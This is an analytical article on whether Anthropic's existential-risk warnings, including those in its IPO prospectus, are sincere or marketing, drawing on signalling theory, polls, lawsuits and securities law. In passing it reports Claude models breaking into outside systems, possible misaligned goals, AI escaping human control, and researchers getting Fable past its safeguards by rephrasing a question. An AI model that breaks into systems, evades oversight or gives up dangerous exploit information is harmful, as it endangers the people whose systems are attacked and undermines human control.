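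David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, has made a similar accusation. Axios reported in December that he had called Amodei's latest proposals for AI legislation "regulatory capture". He has also claimed that a slowdown would serve the labs' liability interests. Presumably a lab that released fewer dangerous models would face fewer lawsuits, and if every lab slowed down together, none would fall behind the others by being careful.

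The labs might well benefit in this way, but the threat of lawsuits is partly meant to make companies careful. Sacks would have a stronger case against a slowdown law that also gave the labs immunity for models they had already released. His argument also works only if the models are dangerous, since a company with harmless products has little liability to escape. It is therefore hard to combine his argument with the claim that the labs have invented the danger.

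### Newport's dilemma

Newport wrote his essay in response to *When AI Builds Itself*, a report that Anthropic published in June about AI systems that improve themselves, possibly beyond human control. He asked readers to imagine that Ford had published a slick paper warning that its F-150 pickups might soon burst into flames. In the imagined paper, an animation shows trucks catching fire one after another, and Ford concludes that the fires would be bad but that it can do nothing about them as long as "less cautious" carmakers exist.

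His argument has five steps:

1. A company that issues such warnings either believes that its products might cause widespread harm or does not.
2. If it believes this, the only moral response is to stop building at once and use all its resources to try to stop the other labs.
3. If it does not believe this, it is frightening millions of people to enrich a few large shareholders.
4. The AI companies continue both to build and to warn.
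5. They are therefore acting wrongly whatever they believe.

To escape the charge of doom marketing, a company should stop building AI if it believes its warnings and stop issuing them if it doesn't.

The first step treats belief as all or nothing, but people can think a disaster is possible without thinking it likely. Ford knows that a few of its trucks will catch fire, and nobody expects it to close its factories because of that. But this distinction doesn't help Anthropic much, given the probabilities its own people have stated. American aviation regulators want a failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. No regulator would accept a risk anything like Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% for an ordinary product.

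The Ford comparison is persuasive because it is clear what a carmaker should do about such a defect. Under US law, it must tell the federal safety regulator within five working days of identifying the defect, and must normally repair the vehicles for free. Anthropic's gravest warnings, by contrast, concern systems that do not exist yet and a problem that nobody knows how to fix. That could be a reason for more caution, since Ford knows how to build trucks that do not catch fire.

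A more important difference is who gets hurt. A fire in a Ford truck mostly endangers people near it, and the danger ends if Ford stops selling the truck. If Anthropic stopped building AI, another company's AI could still kill everyone, including Anthropic's former customers and staff. The main defence of Anthropic starts from this difference.

### When stopping alone would help

Anthropic's defenders say that if only Anthropic stopped, less careful companies would take the lead. Amodei calls the company's strategy a "race to the top", in which a company at the frontier shows how to build AI responsibly and so raises standards across the industry. Seymour thinks this reasoning turns the risk of AI into a reason to build it, since the more dangerous AI seems, the more important it becomes for conscientious people to build it first.

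The defence can still be correct, but only if several conditions hold. Anthropic's rivals would have to carry on without it and reach dangerous capabilities at about the same time. Anthropic would have to be safer than they are, and remain so when it built the dangerous system with competitors close behind. Its participation must also not speed up its rivals so much that the added danger cancels the benefit of its care.

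The last condition is demanding because a modest increase in haste elsewhere can outweigh a large advantage in safety at Anthropic. To use invented numbers, suppose that the chance of catastrophe is 20% if Anthropic quits and the others continue. If Anthropic stays, it has a 25% chance of being the first to build a dangerous system, and its greater care would reduce the risk in that case to 12%. If the risk from the others stays at 20%, the total is 0.25 × 12% + 0.75 × 20%, or 18%, so Anthropic makes the world slightly safer by staying. But if the extra competition raises the risk from the others to 23%, the total is 20.25%, and Anthropic would have done better to quit.

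Nobody can measure these quantities well. Several of Anthropic's founders worked on GPT-3, the language model that did much to start the present race, and the company has just raised more than $81 billion from the public to compete in it. However, *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a pseudonymous essay that mostly criticises the company, accepts that it has probably improved some competitors' safety practices, and counts the political influence that comes with commercial success among the points in Anthropic's favour.

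CA23 is more doubtful that Anthropic will still be careful when it matters. It infers that the company plans to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then use its lead over competitors to pause and work on safety. The essay predicts a lead of less than a month, which would leave Anthropic very little time to solve problems that researchers have worked on for years.

Every competitor can also make the same defence. Suppose three labs each believe they are the most careful and that the other two would be reckless. At most one of them can be right, but each keeps building because of the other two. Outsiders cannot identify the careful lab from the argument alone, because a reckless lab would make the same argument. They would need evidence about how each company behaves, preferably from people the companies do not pay.

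Newport rejected a version of this defence that refers to China, telling PBS that no principle of consumer safety allows a company to release a harmful product because another country is releasing one too. This is true of ordinary products, and a court would probably reject the excuse. But Anthropic's defenders claim that total harm is lower if Anthropic takes part, not that harm by others gives it a right to cause harm, and Newport's principle does not refute their claim.

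Even if this defence succeeds, it justifies building only while the others continue. A company that believes its rivals force it to race should want them all to slow down, and should be willing to make sacrifices to bring that about. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026) was unsure whether it could be moral to build a technology that threatens everyone in order to do it more safely than the competition. But he was confident that anyone who takes on that responsibility has an even greater responsibility to do everything possible to "*change the circumstances*".

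### Anthropic's calls for a slowdown

Newport's parody suggests that Anthropic had given up, but in the same month, according to Bloomberg Law, the company wrote that the world might benefit from a slowdown in AI development if its global peers agreed and someone could set up a way to enforce the agreement. One would expect this position from a company that races only because others do. It also required little of Anthropic, since the conditions were far from being met and the company could keep building in the meantime.

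Amodei called for a slowdown again in September, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Axios reported that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, backed the call, as did Elon Musk. If they meant it, their support weakened the claim that rivals would never stop, at least for the leading American companies. Each could still doubt the others' sincerity, and none could commit the Chinese labs to a slowdown.

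Anthropic was slow to turn the call into a legislative proposal. A draft bill it had shared privately with congressional offices leaked in October, and it did not include the ideas from Amodei's essay. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said the ideas were so new that Anthropic was still working out "if or how" they could become policy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that people understand a draft bill as a statement of what its sponsor wants. He considered it a very bad sign that Anthropic was still offering this one as late as September.

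In November Amodei published a second part of the essay with more specific proposals. He wanted laws that would require outside tests and evaluators inside the labs, and let the government block risky training. He also suggested that labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposed a general pause.

These proposals are evidence against the idea that competition is only an excuse, because they would restrict Anthropic along with everyone else. A delay of 60 to 90 days would hurt a company that relies on AI-accelerated research to keep up with its rivals. But the only proposal Anthropic has promised to adopt on its own is embedded evaluators, and it has dropped its earlier pledge to pause alone. Newport asked for a company that would stop building and put all its resources into stopping the others, and Anthropic falls far short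 of that.

### Cynicism, habit and legal advice

Newport called it "equally monstrous" for companies to issue warnings they do not believe. He accused such companies of "laundering the anxiety of millions", and he considers that anxiety a serious harm because people write to tell him how miserable the warnings make them. But he was less accusatory nine days after the essay, when PBS asked him what the companies had to gain.

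He said there were many possible explanations and he did not know which mattered most. Talk of danger makes a technology seem more important, so investors worry less about a company's current revenue. It helps recruit engineers in San Francisco, where apocalyptic ideas about AI are common, and it might lead to regulations that favour large companies. But "more than any of those other explanations", he thought, this is simply how people in Silicon Valley talk. For many of them, he said, the idea that machines might replace humanity is "quasi-religious".

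That explanation weakens the cynical half of Newport's dilemma, because people with quasi-religious ideas about AI generally believe them. If he is right about the culture, Anthropic's leaders are mostly believers, and the dispute returns to whether it would help for Anthropic to stop alone. He could reply that people often profess beliefs that don't affect what they do. Someone might repeat a prophecy because all their colleagues do, without ever letting it change their decisions. His dilemma omits this possibility, which is neither conviction nor fraud.

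Newport's best evidence that the warnings were calculated concerns jobs. He recalled that AI executives spent months predicting the end of white-collar work, then softened those predictions in the spring, around the time Anthropic and OpenAI began talking to bankers about going public. Amodei, in Newport's paraphrase, said he had only ever meant that AI would automate parts of those jobs. The timing suggests that the companies were thinking of investors, but if frightening predictions raised a company's value, executives should have repeated them before an offering instead of softening them. Newport said the companies then turned to warnings about self-improving AI, and he found the whole pattern too erratic to be a "grand game of 4D chess".

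Amodei also passed up a chance to sound alarming in September. So8res recounts that the television journalist Anderson Cooper asked him if he really believed that AI could kill all humans. Amodei changed the subject, and the closest he came to answering was saying that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". Someone selling doom would have welcomed the question. But his reply is also hard to reconcile with an estimate of 10% to 25%, so it is better evidence against doom marketing than for his candour.

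Sincerity and self-interest can also support each other. Ben Thompson (2026), in *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, argued that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to pursue its business interests aggressively, and even to challenge the US government. Leaders who are convinced that the world is safer with Anthropic in front can see every commercial success as a success for safety, without lying. Ivan Vendrov (2026), in *Anthropic are the Good Guys*, recalled a "fear-greed complex" that had paralysed him when he worked at the company three years earlier. If the same people felt both emotions, it may not be possible to say clearly which was the real motive.

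DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) attributed the prospectus's warning to securities law. Suppose that Anthropic's directors privately put the chance of a catastrophe at 1%. They would not be expecting one or inventing the risk, and their lawyers would still tell them to include the warning. Newport's advice to stop warning makes more sense for a report like *When AI Builds Itself*, which no law required Anthropic to publish.

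Newport wants AI companies to behave like the makers of normal products by explaining the benefits, justifying the costs and affirming that they have "no intention of causing existential damage". But the danger comes mostly from accidents, which can happen without a company intending them, as when a Ford truck catches fire. A commenter on his post pointed to the fossil fuel companies, which knew in the 1970s that their products posed grave risks and worked hard to conceal this. An AI company that followed their example would cause less anxiety, but the public would learn about the risks later.

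Writing as a computer scientist, Newport also assured readers that companies could build revolutionary AI products "without any fears" of moving towards existential harm. Evidence since June has weakened his argument on at least one point, because METR's November assessment attributed most of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's progress to AI. The self-improvement that Anthropic wrote about in June can no longer be dismissed as just a scare story, though the speed-up is not a loss of control.

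### Heaven's critique of the filing as a story

Will Douglas Heaven, a senior editor at MIT Technology Review, criticised the prospectus on the day it became public. In his article, "Will the real Anthropic please stand up", he considered the filing a master class in controlling a narrative and thought Anthropic had spent years practising. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Anthropic's IPO Filing and Its AI Narrative* (2026) summarised the article, and 观察者网 published it in Chinese as *Anthropic，以“救世主”为名粉饰万亿野心* (2026) ("Anthropic: dressing up trillion-dollar ambitions in the name of a 'saviour'").

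He sees the same story in the company's other public statements. In October, co-founder Jack Clark told economists and bankers at an International Monetary Fund meeting in Bangkok that the singularity, the point at which technology outstrips its makers, had already begun. Another co-founder, Chris Olah, told an audience at the Vatican that Anthropic had found internal states in its models that functionally resemble joy, fear and grief. In the prospectus, Anthropic asks buyers to think of buying shares as taking part in a greater undertaking, not merely as a transaction.

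According to Heaven, Anthropic presents its technology as mysterious and dangerous, treats its arrival as inevitable, and insists that Anthropic is the company to trust with it. He asked which investor would not want to be part of that. The defence from competition similarly holds that someone will build the technology anyway and that Anthropic will be more careful than the rest. Anthropic therefore gives the public much the same reason to tolerate its work as it gives investors to buy its shares. The company has a financial interest in believing that reason, though it may still be true.

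Heaven argued that when nobody knows what will happen, people cling to whoever sounds certain, and that can be a company with a good story. He did not claim that Anthropic is wrong about AI. His criticism concerns the effect of the warnings, and perhaps the motive behind them, but leaves open whether they are exaggerated.

One of Newport's examples is weaker than it looks, because the passage he quoted is mainly about money. He was startled that Anthropic's list of business risks included its handling of questions about whether its models can feel anything or deserve moral consideration, and he joked that it might be a problem if Claude woke up. In the passage, Anthropic tells investors that it may adopt protections for its models that the law does not require, and that these could raise its costs or make its products less valuable. In 2025 it gave some Claude models the ability to end abusive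 conversations, partly out of concern for the models' possible welfare. Shareholders have a reason to know about such policies whatever they think of machine consciousness.

Heaven wrote that a conventional technology company, without what he called science-fiction role-play, would be much easier to read. Two days later, Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic had tried too hard to sound like a conventional technology company. Heaven read the filing alongside the founders' speeches and their appeal to shareholders, while Mowshowitz looked for a plain statement about extinction and found a cautious one. If Anthropic's leaders believe what they say in public, a more conventional prospectus would have been easier to read but less honest about their views.

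Heaven asked how far the public should trust Anthropic to regulate itself. He had been following an exchange on X in which Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, asked why anyone should trust the company after the draft bill leaked. Amodei defended his record and admitted making mistakes. Heaven raised the possibility of giving outside testers access to Anthropic's models on terms the company does not set. They could examine whether the warnings are exaggerated, even if nobody ever learned why Anthropic issued them.

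## Evidence on whether the warnings help or hurt the company

The public can see some of what Anthropic has gained and lost by talking about danger, though nobody outside the company can observe its motives. If the warnings bring in business, they work as marketing whatever the company intends. Warnings that drive business away are harder to explain as marketing, and they may also be more believable, because people seldom give up business to say things they don't mean.

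### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and nobody can check or enforce it. In a 1982 paper, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that cheap talk can still carry some information if the speaker's interests are close enough to the listener's. Unlike a driver telling a friend which road is icy, a company selling shares has several reasons to lie, so buyers look for evidence that the company would lose a lot by faking.

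Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains how this could work. In his example, employers cannot tell which applicants are worth 1 to them and which are worth 2. Education makes nobody more productive, but an amount *y* of it costs the less productive applicants *y* and the more productive ones only *y*/2. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with a certain amount of education and 1 to everyone else, so that getting the education raises an applicant's pay by 1. If the required amount is between 1 and 2, it costs the less productive applicants more than 1 and the more productive ones less than 1. Only the more productive applicants then get the education, which confirms the employers' belief that educated applicants are more productive. If education cost both groups the same, employers could not use it to tell them apart.

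The same reasoning applies to AI companies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one company sincerely fears a catastrophe and another does not. Either would earn an extra $6 billion if customers and investors believed it was sincere. Printing a warning costs almost nothing. Delaying a model for three months would cost either company $8 billion in profit, but the sincere company values the reduction in danger at $5 billion.

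| Act | Reward for seeming sincere | Lost profit | Sincere company's net gain | Insincere company's net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Printing a warning | $6 billion | about $0 | $6 billion | $6 billion |
| Delaying a model | $6 billion | $8 billion | $3 billion | −$2 billion |
| Delaying a model, with a larger reward | $9 billion | $8 billion | $6 billion | $1 billion |

The sincere and insincere companies both print the warning, so sensible readers stop rewarding it. If seeming sincere is worth $6 billion, a delay that would cost the insincere company $8 billion still distinguishes the two, because copying it would leave that company $2 billion worse off. But if seeming sincere is worth $9 billion, the insincere company gains $1 billion by delaying, so it delays too. The more investors reward companies for looking careful, the more a company has to sacrifice to show that it is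 sincere.

A mandatory risk factor hurts a company even less than the warning in the table, because companies are rarely sued for including one and risk lawsuits if they leave it out. The existential warning could pass Spence's test only if it drove buyers away and an insincere company minded losing them more than a sincere one did. Even then, both companies would include the warning if their lawyers insisted, so it wouldn't show which one was sincere.

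The accounts of actual incidents are more believable because a company would gain little by inventing four break-ins and could be liable for misdescribing real ones. Investors therefore have reason to trust these accounts, but they can infer little from them about how much Anthropic's leaders fear human extinction.

Amodei prefers to point to the company's conduct. In his October reply to Nathan Calvin, he listed decisions that he said had been very costly to Anthropic and had made AI safer. They included strict filters against biological misuse, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, and a recent contribution of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summed up the reply as saying that Anthropic "sends plenty of costly signals". Calvin's list had included $500 billion in deals for computing power, the end of Anthropic's promise to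 pause alone, and a letter to Congress that blamed Claude's break-ins on a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals. The company later walked back the letter.

At the offering price, 5% of the company would be worth tens of billions of dollars. That may be the largest sacrifice on Amodei's list, but a company could make it out of generosity rather than fear. The biological filters are better evidence of fear, because a company that didn't believe in the danger would have little reason to turn away paying customers over it. Mowshowitz agrees that the decisions were expensive and doesn't regard any of them as a scheme, but he thinks other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. Those forced decisions are no better evidence of what the company believes than warnings it was required to give.

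### Safety as a selling point

Anthropic states in the S-1 that its "safety-focused positioning" may attract enterprise customers. Schuler objected that no lawyer would compel a company to write this. He is right about this specific claim, because the SEC's rules cover competitive conditions that matter to the business but don't require a company to credit its sales to its reputation. Fear of lawsuits therefore doesn't explain the statement well, and the statement is good evidence that Anthropic thinks a reputation for safety helps it sell.

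Amodei told Fortune that Anthropic's emphasis on safety had assured corporate buyers that its models were less risky than competitors' (Gioino, 2026, *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*).

Marketing Claude as safer than its competitors is different from warning that AI is dangerous. A bank choosing an AI model wants one that keeps its data private, follows instructions and doesn't delete its files. Evidence that Claude is better at this would help Anthropic win the contract. A warning that advanced AI could kill everyone gives the bank no such evidence, and it applies to every developer's models. Elsewhere in the filing, Anthropic says its public stance on safety could also hurt its business by provoking politicians.

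The warnings could still help indirectly. Few buyers would pay extra for the safest model if they thought all models were harmless, so Anthropic may be raising a worry that its product then relieves. Dotan, Weber and colleagues (2026) described a more direct way to profit from such worries in *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger*. In September, as people discussed rogue AI after a hack involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, OpenAI and Anthropic stood to profit from selling cyber-defence tools. But those customers had an actual attack to worry about as well as a warning.

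A reputation for safety also makes failures more damaging. In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Rolfes treated rogue AI as an operational risk that could lead to lawsuits, slower releases and lost trust among business customers. Rolfes also called safety central to Anthropic's brand. Customers who chose Claude because its maker seemed careful have more reason to leave when Claude breaks into other people's systems.

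Gioino thinks talking about safety puts people off. She compares Anthropic to the airlines, which learned long ago to keep the word "safety" out of their advertising. The historian Richard Popp found that by the 1930s airlines avoided showing mountains, night flights, large bodies of water or maintenance work, because these might remind people of crashes. Pan Am departed from this practice in the 1980s by advertising its security, and in December 1988 a bomb destroyed one of its planes over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people.

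The bombing is weak evidence about advertising, since it would have harmed Pan Am whatever the airline had said beforehand. The older taboo is better evidence, at least of what advertisers believed. But the airlines were trying to win over nervous passengers, while corporate buyers of AI have to ask about its risks anyway.

Recent polls show that the public is wary of AI. A Gallup survey cited by Gioino found that nearly half of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, up sharply from a year earlier. In a Quinnipiac poll, more than three-quarters of Americans said they trusted AI only rarely or sometimes. Amodei denies that executives' warnings are to blame. He thinks the industry has yet to deliver enough of the benefits it promised, such as cures for diseases.

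The polls cannot settle whether the warnings help or hurt Anthropic, because people heard the warnings along with news about jobs, hacking and other effects of AI. The polls also show that Americans have used AI more and more while distrusting it, so distrust is a poor guide to sales. The warnings might damage the technology's reputation without losing Anthropic many customers.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

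In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release to the public, mainly because of its hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access so they could secure their software. Newport considered this marketing. Thompson wrote that he sympathised with cynics who take that view, since only two months later Anthropic released Fable, a version of Mythos with safeguards, to everyone.

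Anthropic had a genuine capability to worry about when it restricted Mythos, which counts against the view that the restriction was a stunt. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, or turn them into working attacks. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend. Epoch AI was less sure how much Mythos had improved at finding flaws in practice.

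A company can restrict a dangerous model and also benefit from the publicity. Saying that a product is too powerful to sell makes it sound impressive, and some of the organisations with early access may have been potential customers.

The short delay before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June is also ambiguous. The model's safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. If building those safeguards and giving others time to fix their software took two months, a careful company would have waited about that long. A company that only wanted attention would also have kept the delay short, to release the model before rivals caught up.

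Outsiders would learn more from what the restriction cost Anthropic than from how long it lasted. Amodei included the delay of Mythos in his list of expensive decisions, but how much Anthropic gave up depends partly on whether it had the computing power to serve Mythos widely. Thompson notes that demand for computing power has exceeded supply. Rijo reports that $5 billion of short-term computing helped turn Anthropic's second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a third-quarter loss of $567 million. If Anthropic was already short of capacity in April, it could have used the same chips to serve its other models, and holding Mythos back would have cost it less than it seems.

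Thompson also asked why a company that thought Mythos so dangerous would release Fable at all. He found the decision understandable for commercial reasons. AI labs have lost tens of billions of dollars building models that cheaper competitors soon imitate, and he expects the most valuable position in the industry to be a direct relationship with users, which a lab cannot build with a model it keeps to itself. This would explain the June release, but it doesn't settle whether Anthropic was sincere in April.

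### What the warnings have cost

Anthropic's most visible losses came from its disputes with the US government, but the warnings were not the main cause of all of these disputes. The Pentagon dispute began when Anthropic refused terms that would have allowed mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump announced that he had ordered the whole federal government to stop using Anthropic's products, according to Nolan. The Department of War then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. By June, the department had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other suppliers, according to *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026).

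A company could have lost the same business by refusing the same terms, and could probably have kept it by accepting them, whether or not it talked about extinction.

Anthropic's speech may have played some part in the dispute. In August a federal district court ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic in violation of the First Amendment. In September a divided appeals panel upheld a parallel designation made under a different law, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear that case. But even if the district court was right, the dispute was about what the military may do with Claude, so Anthropic lost the contracts more because of its principles than because of its predictions. Anthropic also told investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts decide, and that customers might delay purchases or ask for extra protection in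 their contracts.

The warnings probably had more to do with the export controls in June. According to press reports that Roytburg cites, Amazon researchers got Fable to reveal information about software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question, and reported this to the White House. The Commerce Department issued the order that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide three days after Fable's release. The company replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and that rival models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without the rephrasing.

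If Anthropic was right about its rivals, the government treated similar capabilities differently. One possible reason is that Anthropic had said publicly for two months that Mythos was too dangerous for the public, which gave officials cause to watch it closely. But Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon, which could explain the difference just as well. Officials were also responding to a demonstration, so the warning was at most a contributing cause. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Roytburg that anyone investing in such powerful technology should have expected the government to intervene. He also thought that foreign customers might move to suppliers in their own countries.

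*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, argued that talking about existential risk would be a risky strategy for a company because it invites regulation. The June order supports this. The order also doesn't fit the charge of regulatory capture, because it shut down Anthropic's best products and left its rivals' models on sale.

Anthropic told investors that its positions, values, policy advocacy and executives' statements had already drawn criticism from influential politicians, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. The company said it might face investigations, selective enforcement, or worse treatment in government contracts and in visa decisions for its staff. The filing does not name Trump, who had attacked Amodei in September, calling him a "perfect little angel".

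This passage about backlash covers much more than warnings of catastrophe, since Anthropic has also backed political groups and campaigned over AI policy. It is also a risk factor, so if the existential warning deserves less weight because lawyers list every conceivable danger, the warning about backlash does too. The contracts and sales that Anthropic has already lost are better evidence of political costs, but they don't show what caused those costs.

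Anthropic also told investors that it expects to keep speaking out. This is weak evidence of sincerity. A company that issued warnings only for profit would stop once they cost more than they earned, but Anthropic might believe that its warnings are still profitable.

The clearest case of the warnings themselves hurting Anthropic is a lawsuit. On 12 November, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), they want to block further development of the most advanced models under California's unfair business practices laws. They cite company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

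In this lawsuit, the plaintiffs are using the warnings as evidence, which Anthropic had told investors might happen. A court order to stop development would cost the company far more than the Pentagon dispute has. But the case has barely begun, and the plaintiffs might have sued Anthropic even without the warnings, since they also sued Meta, whose leaders have said much less about extinction.

### What the offering price can and cannot show

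Six days after the lawsuit, Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above the range of $70 to $78. Ingram (2026), in *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down*, cites a CNBC report that investors had ordered close to $500 billion of stock, about $400 billion of it from institutions and the rest from individuals. That is about six times the $81 billion on offer. Ingram adds that experienced investors order far more than they want in a popular offering because they expect to receive only part of their order.

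The share price does not show whether the warnings reduced or raised demand, because every buyer could see them and nobody knows what the shares would have sold for without them. If investors would otherwise have paid $90, the warnings cost the sellers $7 on each of 980 million shares, or almost $7 billion, even though the price was above the range. If they would have paid only $80, the warnings brought in an extra $2.9 billion.

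The range is an especially poor benchmark because Anthropic published it six weeks after Reuters reported the existential warning on 28 September. By then, Anthropic and its banks had had time to allow for any effect of the warning on demand. The price could have exceeded the range because they misjudged demand or set the range cautiously, as banks often do. The offering was also a disappointment compared with the rumours Ingram recalls of a valuation closer to $2 trillion.

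Investors had other things to consider, including Anthropic's swing from an operating profit to a loss. Mowshowitz put third-quarter revenue growth at 45%, which he considered poor for Anthropic. He pointed to an impressive competitor from OpenAI, several unpopular Claude models and problems over data retention with Fable. If he is right, customers were responding to the quality of the products, and the extinction warnings had little effect on growth.

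Mowshowitz also used more informative evidence from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. From these he estimated that Anthropic had lost about 4% of its value on the news about its revenue. Economists use the same idea in an event study, which compares a price just before and just after some news and subtracts the movement in similar companies' prices. If Anthropic's shares rose 1% in the hour after Amodei gave a new warning, while other AI companies' shares rose 3%, the warning would appear to have reduced Anthropic's value by about 2%.

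Researchers can run such studies now that the shares trade every day, but two difficulties remain. A warning about AI in general could move every AI company's shares, and subtracting the other companies' returns would hide that shared effect. Warnings also tend to arrive with other news. The September press reports on the draft prospectus, for example, covered Anthropic's rising costs as well as its warnings.

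### Experiments on messages about AI risk

Researchers can avoid these problems by deciding at random who sees a warning. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that did this, with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its potential benefits. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to select whichever results look best.

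The participants worried much more about immediate harms than about existential ones. Headlines about catastrophe made them more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. This counts against the accusation, often made alongside the charge of doom marketing, that companies talk about extinction to distract people from the damage AI already does. Such a strategy would probably fail with ordinary readers, though it might still work on institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on people who treat AI as human, notes that such talk could affect funding and regulators' attention.

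The experiments show that people react to what they read, but they do not establish that warnings raise demand. Hoes and Gilardi measured concern about risks, not trust in a company or willingness to pay for its product. A worried reader might avoid AI altogether or choose the company that seems most careful.

A much smaller survey suggests that people new to the subject are the most easily alarmed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of 89 people before and after a Harvard talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. After the talk, their median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from advanced AI was 70%. Among attendees who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised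 them.

The respondents had chosen to attend, and the survey had no comparison group. It is also unclear whether such alarm would help Anthropic. Soares wants companies to stop building such systems, and anyone who accepts his argument has a reason to boycott Claude.

Research on privacy comes closer to actual purchases. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), 610 people used a simulated shopping site and decided whether to let an AI personalise it. They were substantially less likely to accept when they faced a privacy risk with unknown odds. They were also willing to pay for a label showing whether a future AI system had data security problems, on average somewhat more than the label was worth in theory.

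A warning about extinction gives customers much less reason to stay away than a warning about privacy, because shoppers who refuse personalisation protect their own data, while a customer who refuses to buy Claude is hardly any safer from extinction. If people did treat the two risks in the same way, a vague warning that AI "could" destroy humanity would put customers off, and a certificate from a trustworthy inspector would attract them.

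None of these experiments tested whether people prefer to buy from, or invest in, a company that warns of catastrophe. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) uses a method that could. Each respondent chose six times between two imaginary AI subscriptions, or neither. The subscriptions differed in price, whether humans reviewed conversations, whether the company used them for training, and whether answers contained sponsored content. Researchers can use these choices to work out how much extra people will pay for a feature, and they could include a warning from the company as another feature.

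A good test would also separate the effect of the warning from the effect of the reassurance. Researchers could randomly give people a company's warning about catastrophe, a description of its safeguards, both, or neither. If the safeguards made people willing to pay $5 more a month whether or not they had read the warning, the warning would not be making the safeguards more appealing. If people would pay $5 more for the safeguards alone but $12 more when they had also read the warning, the company would be profiting from the fear it raised. The researchers would need to repeat the test with corporate buyers and investors, who may react differently from consumers.

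Even that test would not measure one possible benefit, because everyone in it would already have heard of the company. A frightening warning that makes the news could bring Anthropic customers just by making Claude better known. In the *Platform Choice* survey, only about 78% of respondents knew of Claude, while 98.9% knew of ChatGPT.

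## Why investors are left to judge a risk to everyone

The day after Anthropic published its S-1, the Singaporean finance columnist Li Ke'ai argued in *Anthropic启动IPO 这场AI盛宴有多大？* (2026) ("Anthropic launches its IPO: how big is this AI feast?") that the market could not value the company on revenue alone. Li wrote in Lianhe Zaobao (联合早报) that because Anthropic had frankly listed catastrophic AI accidents among its risks, investors also had to consider how much liability it might bring.

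This advice is sensible for someone deciding whether to buy, but it leaves investors to judge a danger to humanity while they work out what a share is worth. In June Anthropic (2026) wrote that the offering would depend on market conditions and other factors. No US official had to decide whether the company's work was safe enough for the public to finance. Congress chose that arrangement in 1933, long before AI existed.

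### Disclosure instead of approval

American regulators once judged whether shares were fit to sell. Under a 1911 Kansas law, the state's bank commissioner could bar a company from doing business in the state if he thought it did not promise investors a fair return. Other states passed similar laws. This approach, called merit review, lets a regulator refuse an offering it considers unfair or unsound.

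After the crash of 1929, Congress considered an early draft of the Securities Act that would have given federal officials a similar power to stop a sale if the business was unsound. President Franklin Roosevelt did not want the government to appear to guarantee new shares. He proposed adding "let the seller also beware" to the old rule that buyers should beware. The Act that Congress passed made companies disclose the material facts and left buyers to decide, which is why lawyers call the system disclosure-based.

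SEC staff can question almost anything in a prospectus. They might ask Anthropic how often its models had reached outside systems, or what evidence it used to rule out an attempt to evade oversight. *The LLM Public Offering* (2026), a law-journal blog post, pointed out that the SEC's disclosure rules do not specifically address modern AI risks. The staff therefore have to rely on the general test of materiality. They can ask for a better description of a dangerous model, but they cannot order the company not to build it.

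The SEC can block a registration that is plainly incomplete or inaccurate. It can also issue a stop order, after a hearing, if the document misstates a material fact or leaves out a fact it should contain. Otherwise, a registration takes effect automatically 20 days after the company files it. Companies usually waive the automatic date while the staff finish their review, then ask the SEC to choose an earlier date.

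Congress told the SEC to consider the public interest when it answers such requests, so a bold commission might refuse one because of a danger to humanity. But the company could then wait out the 20 days, as several companies did during the government shutdown in the autumn of 2025. A company could therefore go public after truthfully disclosing a 25% chance of human extinction, even though concealing a much smaller danger would be illegal.

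The ban on claiming SEC approval, which Anthropic had to print on the cover of its S-1, follows from the same choice.
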